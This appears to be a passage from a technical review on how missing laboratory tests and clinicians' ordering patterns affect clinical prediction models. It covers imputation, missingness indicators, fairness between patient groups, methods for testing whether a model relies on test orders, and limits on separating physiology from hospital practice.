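When groups differ in which values are missing, developers often fill each gap with the average for the patient's own group. This seems fairer than using the overall average, but Jeanselme and colleagues proved that it can produce less accurate values for the group it is meant to help. When the same number $c$ fills every gap in a group, the average squared error is

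$$(c - \text{mean of the missing values})^2 + \text{variance of the missing values}.$$

Suppose doctors measure lactate only in the sickest members of a minority group. The group's recorded values average 3.0, those for the whole hospital average 2.0, and the group's unmeasured values would average 1.5. The hospital's recorded average is then closer to the group's missing values than the group's own recorded average is. Developers cannot confirm that this is true of their data, because they would need the values that nobody measured.

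Less accurate filled-in values do not always lead to worse predictions, so Jeanselme and colleagues also compared the predictions. They simulated a majority of 100,000 people and a minority of 1,000 in whom the disease affected the measurements differently. They then removed half of one variable's values in three ways: at random within the minority, as might happen with poor access to care; from people with high values of another variable, as might happen under a guideline; or from people with high values of the variable itself.

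Overall AUROC was similar for every method of filling in missing values, largely because the minority made up only 1% of the population. But when only the minority had missing values, the AUROC for that group differed by more than 0.1 depending on whether the researchers filled them in with the overall average or the group's average. No method produced the smallest difference between groups in all three situations.

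They found a similar problem in real data from 36,296 MIMIC-III patients, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day of intensive care to predict death within the following week. Filling in missing results with the overall average gave an AUROC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. If a hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk, the model using the overall average would miss a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among non-Black patients, while the model using group averages would miss a larger share.

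Two models that look equally good can therefore favour different groups. But chance may explain part of the reversal, because the test set contained only about 3,600 patients, few of whom would have been Black patients who died within the week.

### Whether indicators help or harm disadvantaged groups

Adding measurement indicators improved overall accuracy in the same MIMIC-III study. When missing values were filled in by repeated regression, adding indicators raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.785. When the regression also used ethnicity, adding indicators gave the smallest AUROC gap between Black and non-Black patients of all the methods. But in the corresponding comparisons for sex and insurance, adding indicators widened the gap.

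*Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (2023), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, however, reports that no tested method for handling missing data eliminated racial disparities in a model that directs palliative care. Missingness indicators produced the largest disparities, which would have sent more palliative care resources to white patients. This result comes from a single site, so it does not show that indicators usually have this effect.

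The disagreement makes sense if tests are missing for different reasons in different groups. In a hypothetical population, 9,000 patients have good access to care, 1,000 have poor access, and 10% of each group is sick. In the first group, doctors test 80% of sick patients and 10% of well ones. In the second, testing depends only on whether a patient can get to a clinic, so sick and well patients are tested at the same rate, 40%. The table compares two models that do not use a patient's group as an input.

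| Patients | True risk | Prediction without indicator | Prediction with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, tested | 47% | 10% | 39% |
| Good access, untested | 2.4% | 10% | 3% |
| Poor access, tested | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| Poor access, untested | 10% | 10% | 3% |

The indicator makes predictions much better for the larger group and much worse for the smaller one, so overall accuracy improves. If doctors chose whom to test in the same way in both groups, the indicator would help both. Simulations by Jeanselme and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding indicators helped when high values tended to be missing in both groups, but made predictions worse for the minority when only its members had missing values.

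In the example, a model that also used access to care, and let a missing test affect its predictions differently depending on access, could correctly predict a 10% risk for everyone with poor access. This requires enough patients from the smaller group and an outcome that is recorded whether or not patients are tested, for which death is a fairly safe choice. If the outcome is a positive result on the same test, every untested patient counts as healthy, and the model will learn that their risk is zero whatever their access to care.

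Adding group membership to a model can also cause harm when the outcome reflects a clinician's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that including race made a model less likely to identify Black and Hispanic emergency patients who were later admitted. The model used emergency data from the same Boston hospital as the study by Chang and colleagues. In that study, the hospital admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients matched on age, sex, complaint and triage score, so the model may have learned to reproduce that difference.

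## Tests for reliance on ordering patterns, and what they can prove

A hospital may suspect that its model treats untested patients as healthy. Removing the values, scoring the model before clinicians act, and thinning the measurements all give indirect evidence, mostly from accuracy across many patients. Researchers can also test the finished model directly by editing a patient's record and running the model again, estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, or examining the model's intermediate calculations.

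### Editing a patient's record

The simplest edit is to add an order with a normal result. Take an invented model that predicts death from lactate alone, where $M$ is 1 if staff measured lactate, $x$ is the result and $\sigma$ again squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{death}) = \sigma\big(-3 + M\,[1.2 + 0.6\,(x - 1.8)]\big).$$

A model predicts a 4.7% risk for an untested patient. Adding a normal lactate of 1.0 raises the risk to 9.3%. Lower results reduce the risk in this model, so the increase must come from the order. Deleting an order from a tested patient's record is the same test in reverse. To test whether a model responds to the result, researchers keep the order and change the value. *Vital Trace* (2026) does this by capping a rising lactate at 2.0 and checking that the predicted risk falls.

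The rise from 4.7% to 9.3% isn't necessarily a mistake, because a worried doctor may have had good reason to order the test. It becomes a mistake if the hospital starts testing everyone, because a test order then no longer reflects a doctor's concern about the patient.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* describes a real model in which adding a normal measurement would raise the predicted risk. The researchers predicted death from pneumonia with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so readers can see the effect of changing an input on a graph. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, and the data set had a zero in its place. The curve added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for a normal heart rate and subtracted 0.04 for a missing one. Entering a normal heart rate for a patient whose heart rate was missing would therefore raise the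 predicted odds of death by about 30%.

However, no patient in the data had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, apparently because staff left normal ones out. With no examples in that range, the model's curve joined the very low rates to the very high ones. The edited record is unlike any record in the training data, so its prediction depends on how the model happens to fill gaps between examples. Such a prediction could still harm patients at a hospital that does record normal heart rates.

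The more an edit departs from real records, the less it shows about how the model handles real patients. *Clinical outcome prediction under hypothetical interventions* (2022) gives the example of adding heart failure to a young patient's record, when the condition almost always occurs at older ages. Editing test orders can cause the same problem. Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a lactate and blood cultures together, so a record with only the lactate may be unusual. A record that omits the lactate but keeps the antibiotics that followed it may be just as unusual.

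Published studies have mostly edited vital signs, results or treatments, so there is little direct evidence about how models respond to edited test orders. The largest study discussed here, *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025), used 177,507 generated intensive care records to test models that predict death in hospital. The researchers made nearly all of these from the records of five real MIMIC-III patients who had survived with healthy vital signs, replacing one or more of those signs with dangerous values for the whole 48 hours. When they changed a single sign, three of the models recognised only 22% to 38% of the dangerous cases. One neural network's predicted risk barely changed however abnormal the glucose became.

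These failures are worrying, but they aren't evidence that the models relied on orders instead, because the models might have relied on the other vital signs, which stayed normal. A real patient with an extreme glucose level for two days would also have other abnormal results and a lot of treatment, so some of the failures may have occurred because the records were unrealistic. Most of the "correct" answers came from published normal ranges, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases.

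### Controls for edited records

*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added controls that dealt with some of these problems. TWICE is a generative model trained on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in one Massachusetts health system. The researchers inserted a drug order into a patient's record, had the model simulate 50 futures, and compared them with futures in which the model could not order any of the drugs under test. Both sets used the same random numbers, so they were identical up to the inserted order.

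In one scenario, the patient had just had a high potassium result. In the simulations, insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the chance of the next result being below 5.5 by 1.8 percentage points. Potassium chloride raised that chance by 1.3 points, even though it adds potassium. The model had apparently learned what kind of patient receives each drug. For instance, a doctor who gives potassium chloride after a high result may have decided, for reasons not in the record, that the result was false because damaged blood cells had leaked potassium into the sample.

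Pantoprazole, which protects the stomach and shouldn't affect potassium within hours, barely changed the forecasts, so TWICE did not treat every order as a sign of illness. It also predicted some side effects correctly. Insulin raised the predicted chance of low blood sugar by 3.1 points in the potassium scenario, compared with at most 0.6 for the other drugs. Without the potassium chloride control, the correct prediction of insulin's effect on potassium would have looked like more evidence that the model had learned pharmacology.

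An edit can also change which tests the model generates next. Inserting dextrose after a low glucose raised the share of futures with another glucose test within the hour to 48%, compared with 35% in the control group. Lyu and colleagues could judge glucose only in futures that contained a test, so part of the apparent effect of dextrose may come from which futures they counted.

Researchers could use similar controls for test orders by comparing the effect of adding a lactate order with that of adding an order for a test the hospital does for everyone, which should barely change the predicted risk. But they can't check the prediction for an edited record against what happened, because, as *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) points out, nobody can observe the outcome of a history that did not occur. Lyu and colleagues checked patients who had actually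 received one of the drugs and found that inserting the order did not improve the forecasts for them.

### Attributing a prediction to its inputs

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The most common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

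In the invented lactate model, we can compare the patient whose result was 1.0 with an untested patient. Adding the order first, with a placeholder result of 1.8, raises the log-odds by 1.2, and the real result then lowers them by 0.48. Adding the result first changes nothing, because the model does not use results when $M$ is 0, and the order then raises the log-odds by 0.72. Averaged over the two sequences, the contributions are +0.96 for the order and −0.24 for the result.

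One step in this calculation used an impossible record, with a lactate result but no lactate test. This causes no problem for the invented formula, but a neural network trained on real data might give any answer for such a record. *DynSHAP* (2026) warns that existing SHAP methods for time series can create unrealistic records in this way, and that unreliable predictions for these records distort the attributions.

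The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning the patient chosen for comparison. If we compare the same patient with a tested patient whose lactate was 2.3, the order gets no credit because both patients had the test ordered, and the result gets −0.78. Changing the baseline therefore changes the lactate entry's total effect from raising the risk to lowering it. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) makes the general point that the baseline determines what an attribution measures. *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome* (2023) used the average patient as its baseline when it credited missing variables with part of a predicted recovery from brain injury.

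Missingness indicators can receive a substantial share of a model's SHAP importance even when they add almost no accuracy. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, predicted whether patients at a Chinese hospital would have a positive blood culture during their stay. Their model combined many decision trees and used 14 clinical variables, with missing values replaced by medians, plus an indicator of whether each variable was missing. In 11,898 later hospital stays, the indicators received 12.2% of the total SHAP importance. But when the researchers retrained the model without them, the AUROC only changed from 0.798 to 0.797.

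The retrained model may have recovered the ordering pattern from the medians, as tree-based models can. Logistic regression can't do that, and adding the indicators raised its AUROC from 0.766 to 0.776. Age may also have stood in for some of the indicators, because children and adults tend to have different tests. Either way, the 0.797 is for the retrained model, so a hospital can infer little from it about how the first model will behave when ordering changes.

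The opposite error can occur when a model has no missingness indicators but can distinguish filled-in values. SHAP then attributes the effect of a missing test to the laboratory variable, and readers will probably mistake it for a physiological effect. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* found an example in MIMIC-II. A measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen was missing for 60% of patients, mostly because they looked well, and the gaps were filled with the average, about 323. The model's risk curve dropped sharply at 323 and rose again on both sides. Patients with a measured value of 323 had impaired lungs, but the model gave them the same low risk as untested patients. An automatic search for such drops at the average found them in four of 13 continuous variables.

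*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) shows that, for time series, attribution methods that remove or shuffle inputs can also give a measurement a score that depends on later observations. A lactate order at 3 am might then look important partly because of what happened at 5 am.

### Probing internal representations

A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, before making a prediction. A probe tests what information those numbers contain. Researchers freeze the network, collect its representations of many patients, and train a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) on them, as *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) describes. Probes of health-record models usually predict clinical outcomes, but researchers could also train them to predict whether staff measured lactate or which hospital treated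 the patient.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. GRU-D receives the mask as an input, so a probe will probably recover some of it. A probe for the hospital can also succeed for reasons unrelated to ordering. If 70% of one hospital's patients are over 70 and 30% of another's are, and both have the same number of patients, a classifier given only age can name the right hospital 70% of the time. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that logistic regression can't extract.

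Researchers can search more broadly with sparse autoencoders because they need not decide in advance what to look for. These networks rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that early layers of a health-record model had features for single codes, while later layers had features for broader clinical concepts. If researchers found a feature that was active whenever a doctor had ordered a lactate, they would still have to switch it off and see whether the predictions changed.

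Even if these tests established exactly which inputs a model uses, its developers might still want to know whether the relationships it has learned reflect patients' physiology or hospital practices. The review *Medical world models* (2026) says that models built on health records must separate changes in the patient from artefacts of observation "as far as possible". In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues ask how far this separation is possible. Their paper is mathematical and uses no patient data.

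### Coding an unmeasured value as −1

A patient's blood contains some lactate whether or not anyone tests it. But Shahin and colleagues argue that the recorded value does not exist when nobody orders the test, because it is the product of a blood sample, a laboratory machine and a time stamp.

When a patient has no lactate result, developers often enter an impossible number such as −1 because the software needs a value. If four patients have entries of 4.2, 1.1, −1 and −1, the lactate column alone shows that only the first two had the test. The column therefore fully records which patients had the test ordered, and would do so even if doctors ordered tests at random.

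This defeats a method called partial information decomposition, which tries to divide what two sources reveal about an outcome. It separates the information that the sources share, the information unique to each, and the synergy, which is available only from both together. With $\tilde{X}$ for the lactate column including its −1s, the result is always

$$\text{shared} = I(Y;M), \qquad \text{unique to the order} = 0, \qquad \text{synergy} = 0,$$

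and the value gets whatever remains, $I(Y;\tilde{X}) - I(Y;M)$. The proof covers every measure of shared information that meets a few standard axioms and doesn't change when someone relabels the values.

The hospital from the section on changing practice shows how misleading this is. It tests 80% of its 100 sick patients and 10% of its 900 well ones, and knowing who was tested lowers log loss by 0.113. Suppose the laboratory machine is broken and prints random numbers. All the useful information then comes from the orders, but the decomposition classifies the 0.113 as shared between order and value, and none of it as unique to the order.

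Other ways of handling missing results don't solve the problem. If researchers keep only tested patients, everyone has an order, so credit can't be divided between the order and the value. If they fill the gaps with estimates, the credit given to the order depends on how they chose the estimates. This doesn't make the indicator a worse predictor, but it means that the division of credit depends more on how the missing results were coded than on medicine.

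### What the untested patients would have shown

Researchers could instead ask about the lactate level in the blood, which every patient has. They would then need to know how lactate relates to the outcome in untested patients. They can't learn this from the records if the decision to test depends on the lactate level, even indirectly through a doctor's impression of the patient.

With $X^\circ$ for the lactate in the blood, the information it adds beyond the order can lie anywhere between

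$$P(M{=}1)\, I(Y; X^\circ \mid M{=}1)$$

and almost that amount plus $P(M{=}0)\,H(Y \mid M{=}0)$. The first quantity comes from tested patients, and the records contain it. The addition is the uncertainty about the outcome among the untested.

In the same hospital, with its machine repaired, 20 of the 830 untested patients are sick. If their lactates would have looked like everyone else's, testing them would have added nothing. If the lactates would have separated the 20 from the other 810 almost perfectly, testing would have lowered log loss by nearly 0.094. The hospital's records would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show how much testing would have helped. The range of possible reductions is almost as large as the 0.113 reduction that the orders provide.

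Assuming that untested patients resemble tested ones can cause large errors. *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) used a model that estimates blood test results from a heart tracing. It set the cut-off for a raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to match the share of raised results among patients who had the test. In MIMIC-IV, the model classified about 60% of all admissions as having a raised level. The true share is probably lower, because doctors tend to order this test when they suspect inflammation, but nobody measured it. The study used masks to avoid treating unmeasured results as normal, but this did not remove the bias from how doctors select patients for testing.

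### What agreement between hospitals can establish

Biology should be the same in every hospital, whereas ordering habits differ. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that a relationship which holds across hospitals is biological. To check this, researchers take patients to whom a model gives the same representation $Z$, such as the same risk flag, and see whether they have the same outcomes everywhere:

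$$P(Y \mid Z, \text{hospital}) = P(Y \mid Z).$$

Shahin and colleagues prove that this equality follows from three assumptions. First, patients in the same true physiological state have the same chance of the outcome at every hospital, which the paper calls shared biology. Second, the test order and the representation have no effect of their own on the outcome. Third, patients with the same representation have the same mix of true states at every hospital. If outcomes differ, at least one assumption is false, but the comparison can't show which one.

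The paper illustrates this with two hospitals, where 30% and 70% of patients have sepsis. A model flags 90% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others die. These rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table is based on 1,000 patients in each hospital.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
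|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged patients without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 216 + 14 = 230 | 504 + 6 = 510 |
| Mortality among flagged patients | 230 / 340 = 67.6% | 510 / 660 = 77.3% |

Sepsis is equally deadly in both hospitals, but flagged patients die more often in the second because 95% of them have sepsis, compared with 79% in the first.

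But a researcher sees only flags and deaths, and exactly the same data could arise if the flag were always right and the second hospital gave worse care.

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis (first, second hospital) | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Errors by the flag | 10% | none |
| Mortality with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Mortality without sepsis | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
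| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from the first hospital to the second | none | 9.6 points higher risk of death |

About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the gap reliably, but even a million would not be enough to tell which explanation is right, because both predict the same number of flagged and unflagged deaths at each hospital. Which one is right matters a great deal to a patient choosing a hospital.

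Gaps like this are normal. In this two-state setting, one appears whenever the hospitals have different shares of sick patients, the flag is imperfect, and the disease affects the outcome. Finding a gap is therefore weak evidence against shared biology.

Agreement does not prove shared biology either, because differences can cancel out. Suppose half the flagged patients in each hospital have a kidney problem that neither hospital records. At one hospital, 60% of patients with the problem die, as do 80% of those without it. At the other, 70% of each group die. Mortality among flagged patients is 70% at both hospitals, so the comparison shows no difference. Shahin and colleagues accept that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence, so agreement across many pairs of hospitals lends the joint hypothesis some support.

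The argument limits what we can conclude from successful transfer. In Pike's study, summaries of patients' trajectories improved predictions both in Boston and in the eICU hospitals. This is good evidence that the summaries will be useful elsewhere, but it does not establish that they work by capturing physiology.

### How much of a gap different patients could explain

Although the data can't choose between the explanations, researchers can calculate how inaccurate the flag would have to be for the first one to work. If $\varepsilon$ is the flag's error rate, the same in both hospitals and for patients with and without sepsis, then the share of patients with sepsis is

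$$q = \frac{P(\text{flag}) - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

From $q$ we can work out the share of flagged patients who really have sepsis at each hospital. The difference between the two shares is the largest mortality gap that the difference in patients could cause, because sepsis can't raise the risk of death by more than 100 percentage points.

| Assumed error rate of the flag | Largest gap from different patients alone |
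|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 16.0 points |

The flag's error rate must be at least about 6.3% to produce the observed gap of 9.6 points. When the unflagged patients are included, only a rate of exactly 10% reproduces all four mortality figures with equally deadly sepsis. This doesn't prove that biology is shared, because the calculation assumed it. But experts could review a sample of patients and count the flag's errors. An error rate clearly different from 10% would be evidence against shared biology, given the other assumptions.

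### Measurements that can settle the question

Testing every patient removes the influence of ordering, because no patient's result has to be guessed. Some tests are done on nearly every patient, such as the blood count that most hospitals do on admission. Universal testing alone does not remove the differences between the hospitals' patients, as in the example, where both hospitals already had a flag for everyone.

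If a universal test captures everything about a patient's physiology that affects the outcome, and works the same way at every hospital, researchers can compare patients with the same result. A perfect sepsis test would find sepsis in 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at the other. Mortality among patients with sepsis would be the same at both, which would rule out a difference in care. Few real tests capture this much about a patient.

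Two imperfect tests can also be enough. For a condition that patients either have or don't have, the two test results sort each hospital's patients into four groups. The four shares add up to one, so each hospital provides three independent numbers and two hospitals provide six. There are also six unknowns: the share of sick patients at each hospital and two error rates for each test. Researchers can solve for these and then work out mortality among the sick and the well at each hospital. This works only if the share of sick patients differs between the hospitals.

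The method requires each test to be better than chance and equally accurate in both hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, and among those without it, the tests' errors must also be independent of each other and of whether the patient dies. Two markers of inflammation would probably violate this assumption, since recent surgery can raise both in a patient without sepsis. We can't confirm the assumption from the data, but laboratory scientists know quite a lot about what makes particular tests give wrong results.

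### What a critic could contest

In the paper, shared biology means that patients in the same state have the same outcomes at every hospital. The word "biology" is open to objection, because a hospital that gave antibiotics two hours later than another would violate this assumption even if both hospitals' patients had bodies that worked in the same way. The two-hospital example is about whether care differs, and comparing hospitals was never likely to separate biology from treatment.

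A critic could also reject the second explanation on medical grounds, because it requires a flag based on lactate to identify sepsis without error, which no doctor would believe. Shahin and colleagues show that a more complicated version doesn't need a perfect flag, but the broader objection still holds. Their theorem concerns what the records can establish without outside knowledge, and researchers usually have some. Shahin and colleagues largely agree, since their own remedies depend on knowledge about tests that isn't in the records.

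The assumption that ordering a test has no effect of its own is harder to defend. A high lactate often leads to fluids and antibiotics, which can save a patient who would otherwise have died. The order then affects the outcome through treatment, and the paper acknowledges that this changes the form of the problem. Deaths before a test could be done also violate the assumption, so the paper counts only deaths after the testing period. Its framework also covers only a single point in time, whereas on a ward each result influences the next order.

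Some of the paper's mathematics is unsurprising. A column of −1s shows who had no test almost by definition, and statisticians already knew that an imperfect measure of illness can make two groups look different. The paper acknowledges these precedents and presents its contribution as applying them to representations learned from health records. It also allows that partial answers may be possible, such as a limit on how much outcomes for the same illness could differ between hospitals.

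The theorem also doesn't rule out testing whether a particular model responds to test orders. If adding a normal lactate result to a realistic record raises the predicted risk, the model relies on the order for that patient, whatever explains the pattern in the data. A hospital about to change its testing policy can act on that result without knowing whether the rest of what the model learned reflects biology.

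## Imputation and missing-data indicators

Most prediction models need a value for every input, so developers have to decide how to handle a missing one, such as an unmeasured lactate. They can exclude the patient, fill the gap with an estimate, add an indicator that the value is missing, or fit a separate model to patients without the test. Whether each approach works depends on why values are missing and on whether those reasons will still hold when clinicians use the model.

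### Leaving patients out

A complete-case analysis uses only patients who have a recorded value for every input. These patients are rarely a random sample of all patients, and *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* warns that estimates of a model's accuracy are invalid when the sample is not random.

Complete-case analysis can also exclude almost every patient. Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026), in *Prediction modeling from an EHR-derived allostatic load index with informatively missing biomarkers*, used ten measurements to predict hospital admission for 707 patients in North Carolina. Every patient had a blood pressure reading, but only one had a creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, so a complete-case analysis would have kept one patient at most. Developers also need a way to handle missing values when the model is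 in use, because a doctor can't exclude a patient whose record is incomplete.

### Filling every gap with the same number

Suppose a hospital measures lactate in 300 of its 1,000 patients. The results average 3.0, and the other 700 patients would have averaged 1.2. Each patient's risk of death, in percent, is four times their lactate, so the risk averages 12% among tested patients and 4.8% among untested ones.

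Mean imputation fills every gap with the average of the recorded values, here 3.0. In this hospital, it gives 700 patients who are fairly well the lactate of ill ones. A model fitted to the tested patients would then give each untested patient a 12% risk and predict 84 deaths among them instead of about 34. The average would be a reasonable guess if the laboratory had lost the 700 results at random.

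Training the model on the filled-in table also makes its predictions wrong for the tested patients. A straight line fitted by least squares keeps its slope of four percentage points per unit, because the 700 filled-in values all lie at the average and don't affect the slope. But the line moves down to match the overall death rate of 7%. The model then predicts a 7% risk both for a patient with a measured lactate of 3.0, which is too low, and for an untested patient, which is too high.

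| Method | Average prediction, tested patients (true risk 12%) | Prediction, untested patients (true average 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to tested patients, then fill gaps with 3.0 | 12% | 12% |
| Fill gaps with 3.0 in training as well | 7% | 7% |
| Fit to tested patients, then fill gaps with 1.35 | 12% | 5.4% |
| Fill gaps with 3.0 in training and add an indicator | 12% | 4.8% |

The 1.35 in the third row is the midpoint of the normal lactate range used by Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*. Filling in a normal value assumes that doctors skip a test when they expect a normal result. This works well in this example, but it would make a sick patient look healthy if the result was missing because the patient couldn't get to a clinic or was tested elsewhere.

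When patients have repeated tests, developers often carry the last value forward, assuming little has changed. This assumption is weakest when doctors stop testing because the patient has recovered. A patient whose lactate was 4.0 before treatment may then keep that value in the data for days. GRU-D reduces this problem by gradually moving old values towards the average. If a patient has no earlier test, there is no value to carry forward, so developers need another rule.

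### Estimating each missing value

In regression imputation, developers use tested patients to fit an equation that predicts lactate from other recorded variables, such as age, pulse and blood pressure, then use it to fill in lactate for untested patients. Because the equation cannot give the exact value, multiple imputation adds random variation, drawing several plausible values for each gap to produce several completed tables. The developers then fit the prediction model to each table and average the coefficients. When several variables have gaps, the usual software imputes each variable in turn from the others and repeats the cycle until the values settle.

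Both methods normally assume that values are missing at random, which here means that tested and untested patients with the same records have similar lactates. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, doctors tested mainly those who looked grey and clammy. Lactate averaged 2.3 in the tested patients and 1.5 in the untested ones. Because the records don't include how the patients looked, regression imputation would give every untested patient 2.3, and multiple imputation would draw values scattered around 2.3.

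If values are missing at random and risk rises more and more steeply with a measurement, drawing several possible values and averaging the resulting predictions works better than filling in a single value. Suppose the risk of death in per cent equals the square of the lactate, and a patient's unmeasured lactate is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The correct prediction is the average of 1% and 25%, which is 13%. Filling in the average lactate of 3 gives 9%. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* proves that averaging predictions over such draws is optimal if the values are missing at random, the draws come from the right distribution and the model is optimal for complete data.

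Le Morvan and colleagues calculated how large the error from a single filled-in value can be. With one missing value and constant curvature, their result becomes

$$\text{correct prediction} - \text{prediction at the average} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{curvature} \times \text{variance of the missing value}.$$

In the example, the curvature is 2 and the variance is 4, so the gap is four percentage points. If risk rises in a straight line, the curvature is zero and the average is good enough.

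Deep imputation replaces the regression equation with a neural network, which can learn more complicated relationships between variables and over time. *How Deep is your Guess?* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight such models and reviewed the assumptions built into each type. Some generate the data from a distribution with a fixed shape, usually a bell curve. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce data that a second network can't distinguish from real data, often produce common patterns and miss rare but medically important ones. Models that assume gradual change may smooth over a sudden deterioration. Larger models were not reliably better, and accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on how the data were prepared and the models implemented.

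Researchers usually test an imputation method by hiding some recorded values and checking how closely the method recovers them. The hidden values all come from tests that someone chose to do, so the check provides little evidence about untested patients. At the hospital with 300 tested patients, a method that filled every gap with 3.0 would be right on average for the hidden values but 1.8 too high on average for the untested patients.

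### Why the aim matters

Estimating an effect often requires correcting for how patients were selected for testing. Suppose researchers want to know whether early antibiotics prevent deaths, and they use lactate to compare patients who were equally ill. If the patients without a lactate measurement had been tested, those given antibiotics would have averaged 2.0 and the others 1.0. A missing-data indicator puts all of these patients in a single "not measured" group. The treated patients in that group die more often because they were sicker, so the antibiotics can look harmful.

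A prediction model can still predict accurately from the same pattern. If 8% of patients who received antibiotics but had no lactate test died, then 8% is a good estimate of the next such patient's risk. This holds whether the antibiotics, the illness or the doctor's choice of tests accounts for the 8%, as long as doctors keep choosing tests in the same way. Sisk and colleagues therefore describe informative measurement patterns as an opportunity in their review of prediction methods, but acknowledge that the link between testing and outcomes may not hold elsewhere.

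The better of two methods for estimating coefficients can be the worse one for prediction. Analyzing only complete cases can give an unbiased estimate of how risk changes with lactate even when values are missing not at random, as long as missingness does not depend on the outcome given the inputs. In the example with 300 tested patients, the line fitted to them has exactly the right slope, but it can't provide a prediction for someone with no lactate measurement. Conversely, a model can have biased coefficients and still predict well.

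### Imputing without the outcome

Standard advice for multiple imputation is to include the outcome among the variables used to estimate missing values. If patients who died tended to have high lactates, ignoring the deaths would make the imputed lactates too similar in survivors and non-survivors, and the model would underestimate how much lactate matters. But the outcome is not yet known at the bedside, so developers who used it to impute the training data cannot follow the same procedure for a new patient.

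In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) simulated the consequences of using these methods. Each artificial dataset had 10,000 patients, two related predictors and an outcome that occurred in 10% of patients. One predictor was missing for 10% to 75% of patients. The researchers fitted models to half the patients and tested them on the other half, repeating this 200 times for each of 864 combinations of settings.

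When values could also be missing at the bedside, it was better to leave the outcome out of the imputation in both development and testing. Predictions were much better calibrated than with the outcome included in development only, although a measure of overall error differed only slightly. Multiple imputation without the outcome predicted better in this situation even though it gave biased coefficients. When every value would be available at the bedside, multiple imputation with the outcome did best.

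Regression imputation performed poorly whenever it used the outcome. Because it adds no random variation, a lactate value imputed partly from whether the patient died reveals the death, and the model then greatly overestimates how well lactate predicts it. When the outcome was left out, regression imputation often performed as well as multiple imputation, though multiple imputation was more stable across the settings.

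Regression imputation is also easier to use in a hospital, because the software needs only the stored equations. Standard programs for multiple imputation often do not save the imputation model in a reusable form. One workaround is to add the new patient's record to the development data and run the imputation again, which requires a copy of those data and enough computing time. Sisk and colleagues imputed the development and test halves separately, which would be impossible for a single patient. They argue that this made little difference because both halves had the same pattern of missing data.

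Whether multiple imputation includes the outcome may matter less when the outcome is hard to predict. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* examined bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. It found no clear difference in accuracy between multiple imputation with and without the outcome. The predictors explained very little of who became infected, so knowing who was infected presumably helped very little in estimating the missing predictor values.

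### Adding indicators to filled-in values

The missing-indicator method fills each gap and adds an input that marks it. Of the 36 articles in the review by Sisk and colleagues, 24 used indicators or a summary such as the number of tests. In a logistic regression with lactate as its only other input, the prediction is

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,[M x + (1-M)\,c\,] + \gamma\,(1-M)\big),$$

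where $x$ is the measured lactate and $c$ is the number that fills the gaps. Training sets $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\gamma$. For an untested patient, the expression in the outer brackets becomes $\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \gamma$. If the developers change $c$ from 3.0 to 1.35, training can change $\gamma$ to compensate, and every prediction stays the same. This is why the last row of the earlier table is correct even though 3.0 is a poor estimate of an untested patient's lactate.

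In that example, the indicator only corrects for the poor estimate. Tested and untested patients with the same lactate have the same risk, so the model would still predict each patient's risk correctly if doctors began testing everyone. An indicator can also carry information about the outcome that the lactate does not, such as a doctor's unrecorded concern. If doctors then began testing everyone, the model would be wrong for newly tested patients about whom nobody was concerned.

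In a simulation by Sisk and colleagues, adding a missing-data indicator corrected the average predicted risk when missingness depended on the missing value or on the other predictor, even for new patients with complete data. When missingness depended on the outcome, the indicator made the average prediction too low for new patients with complete data, but if new patients could also have missing values, it helped the model predict better than one trained and tested on complete data.

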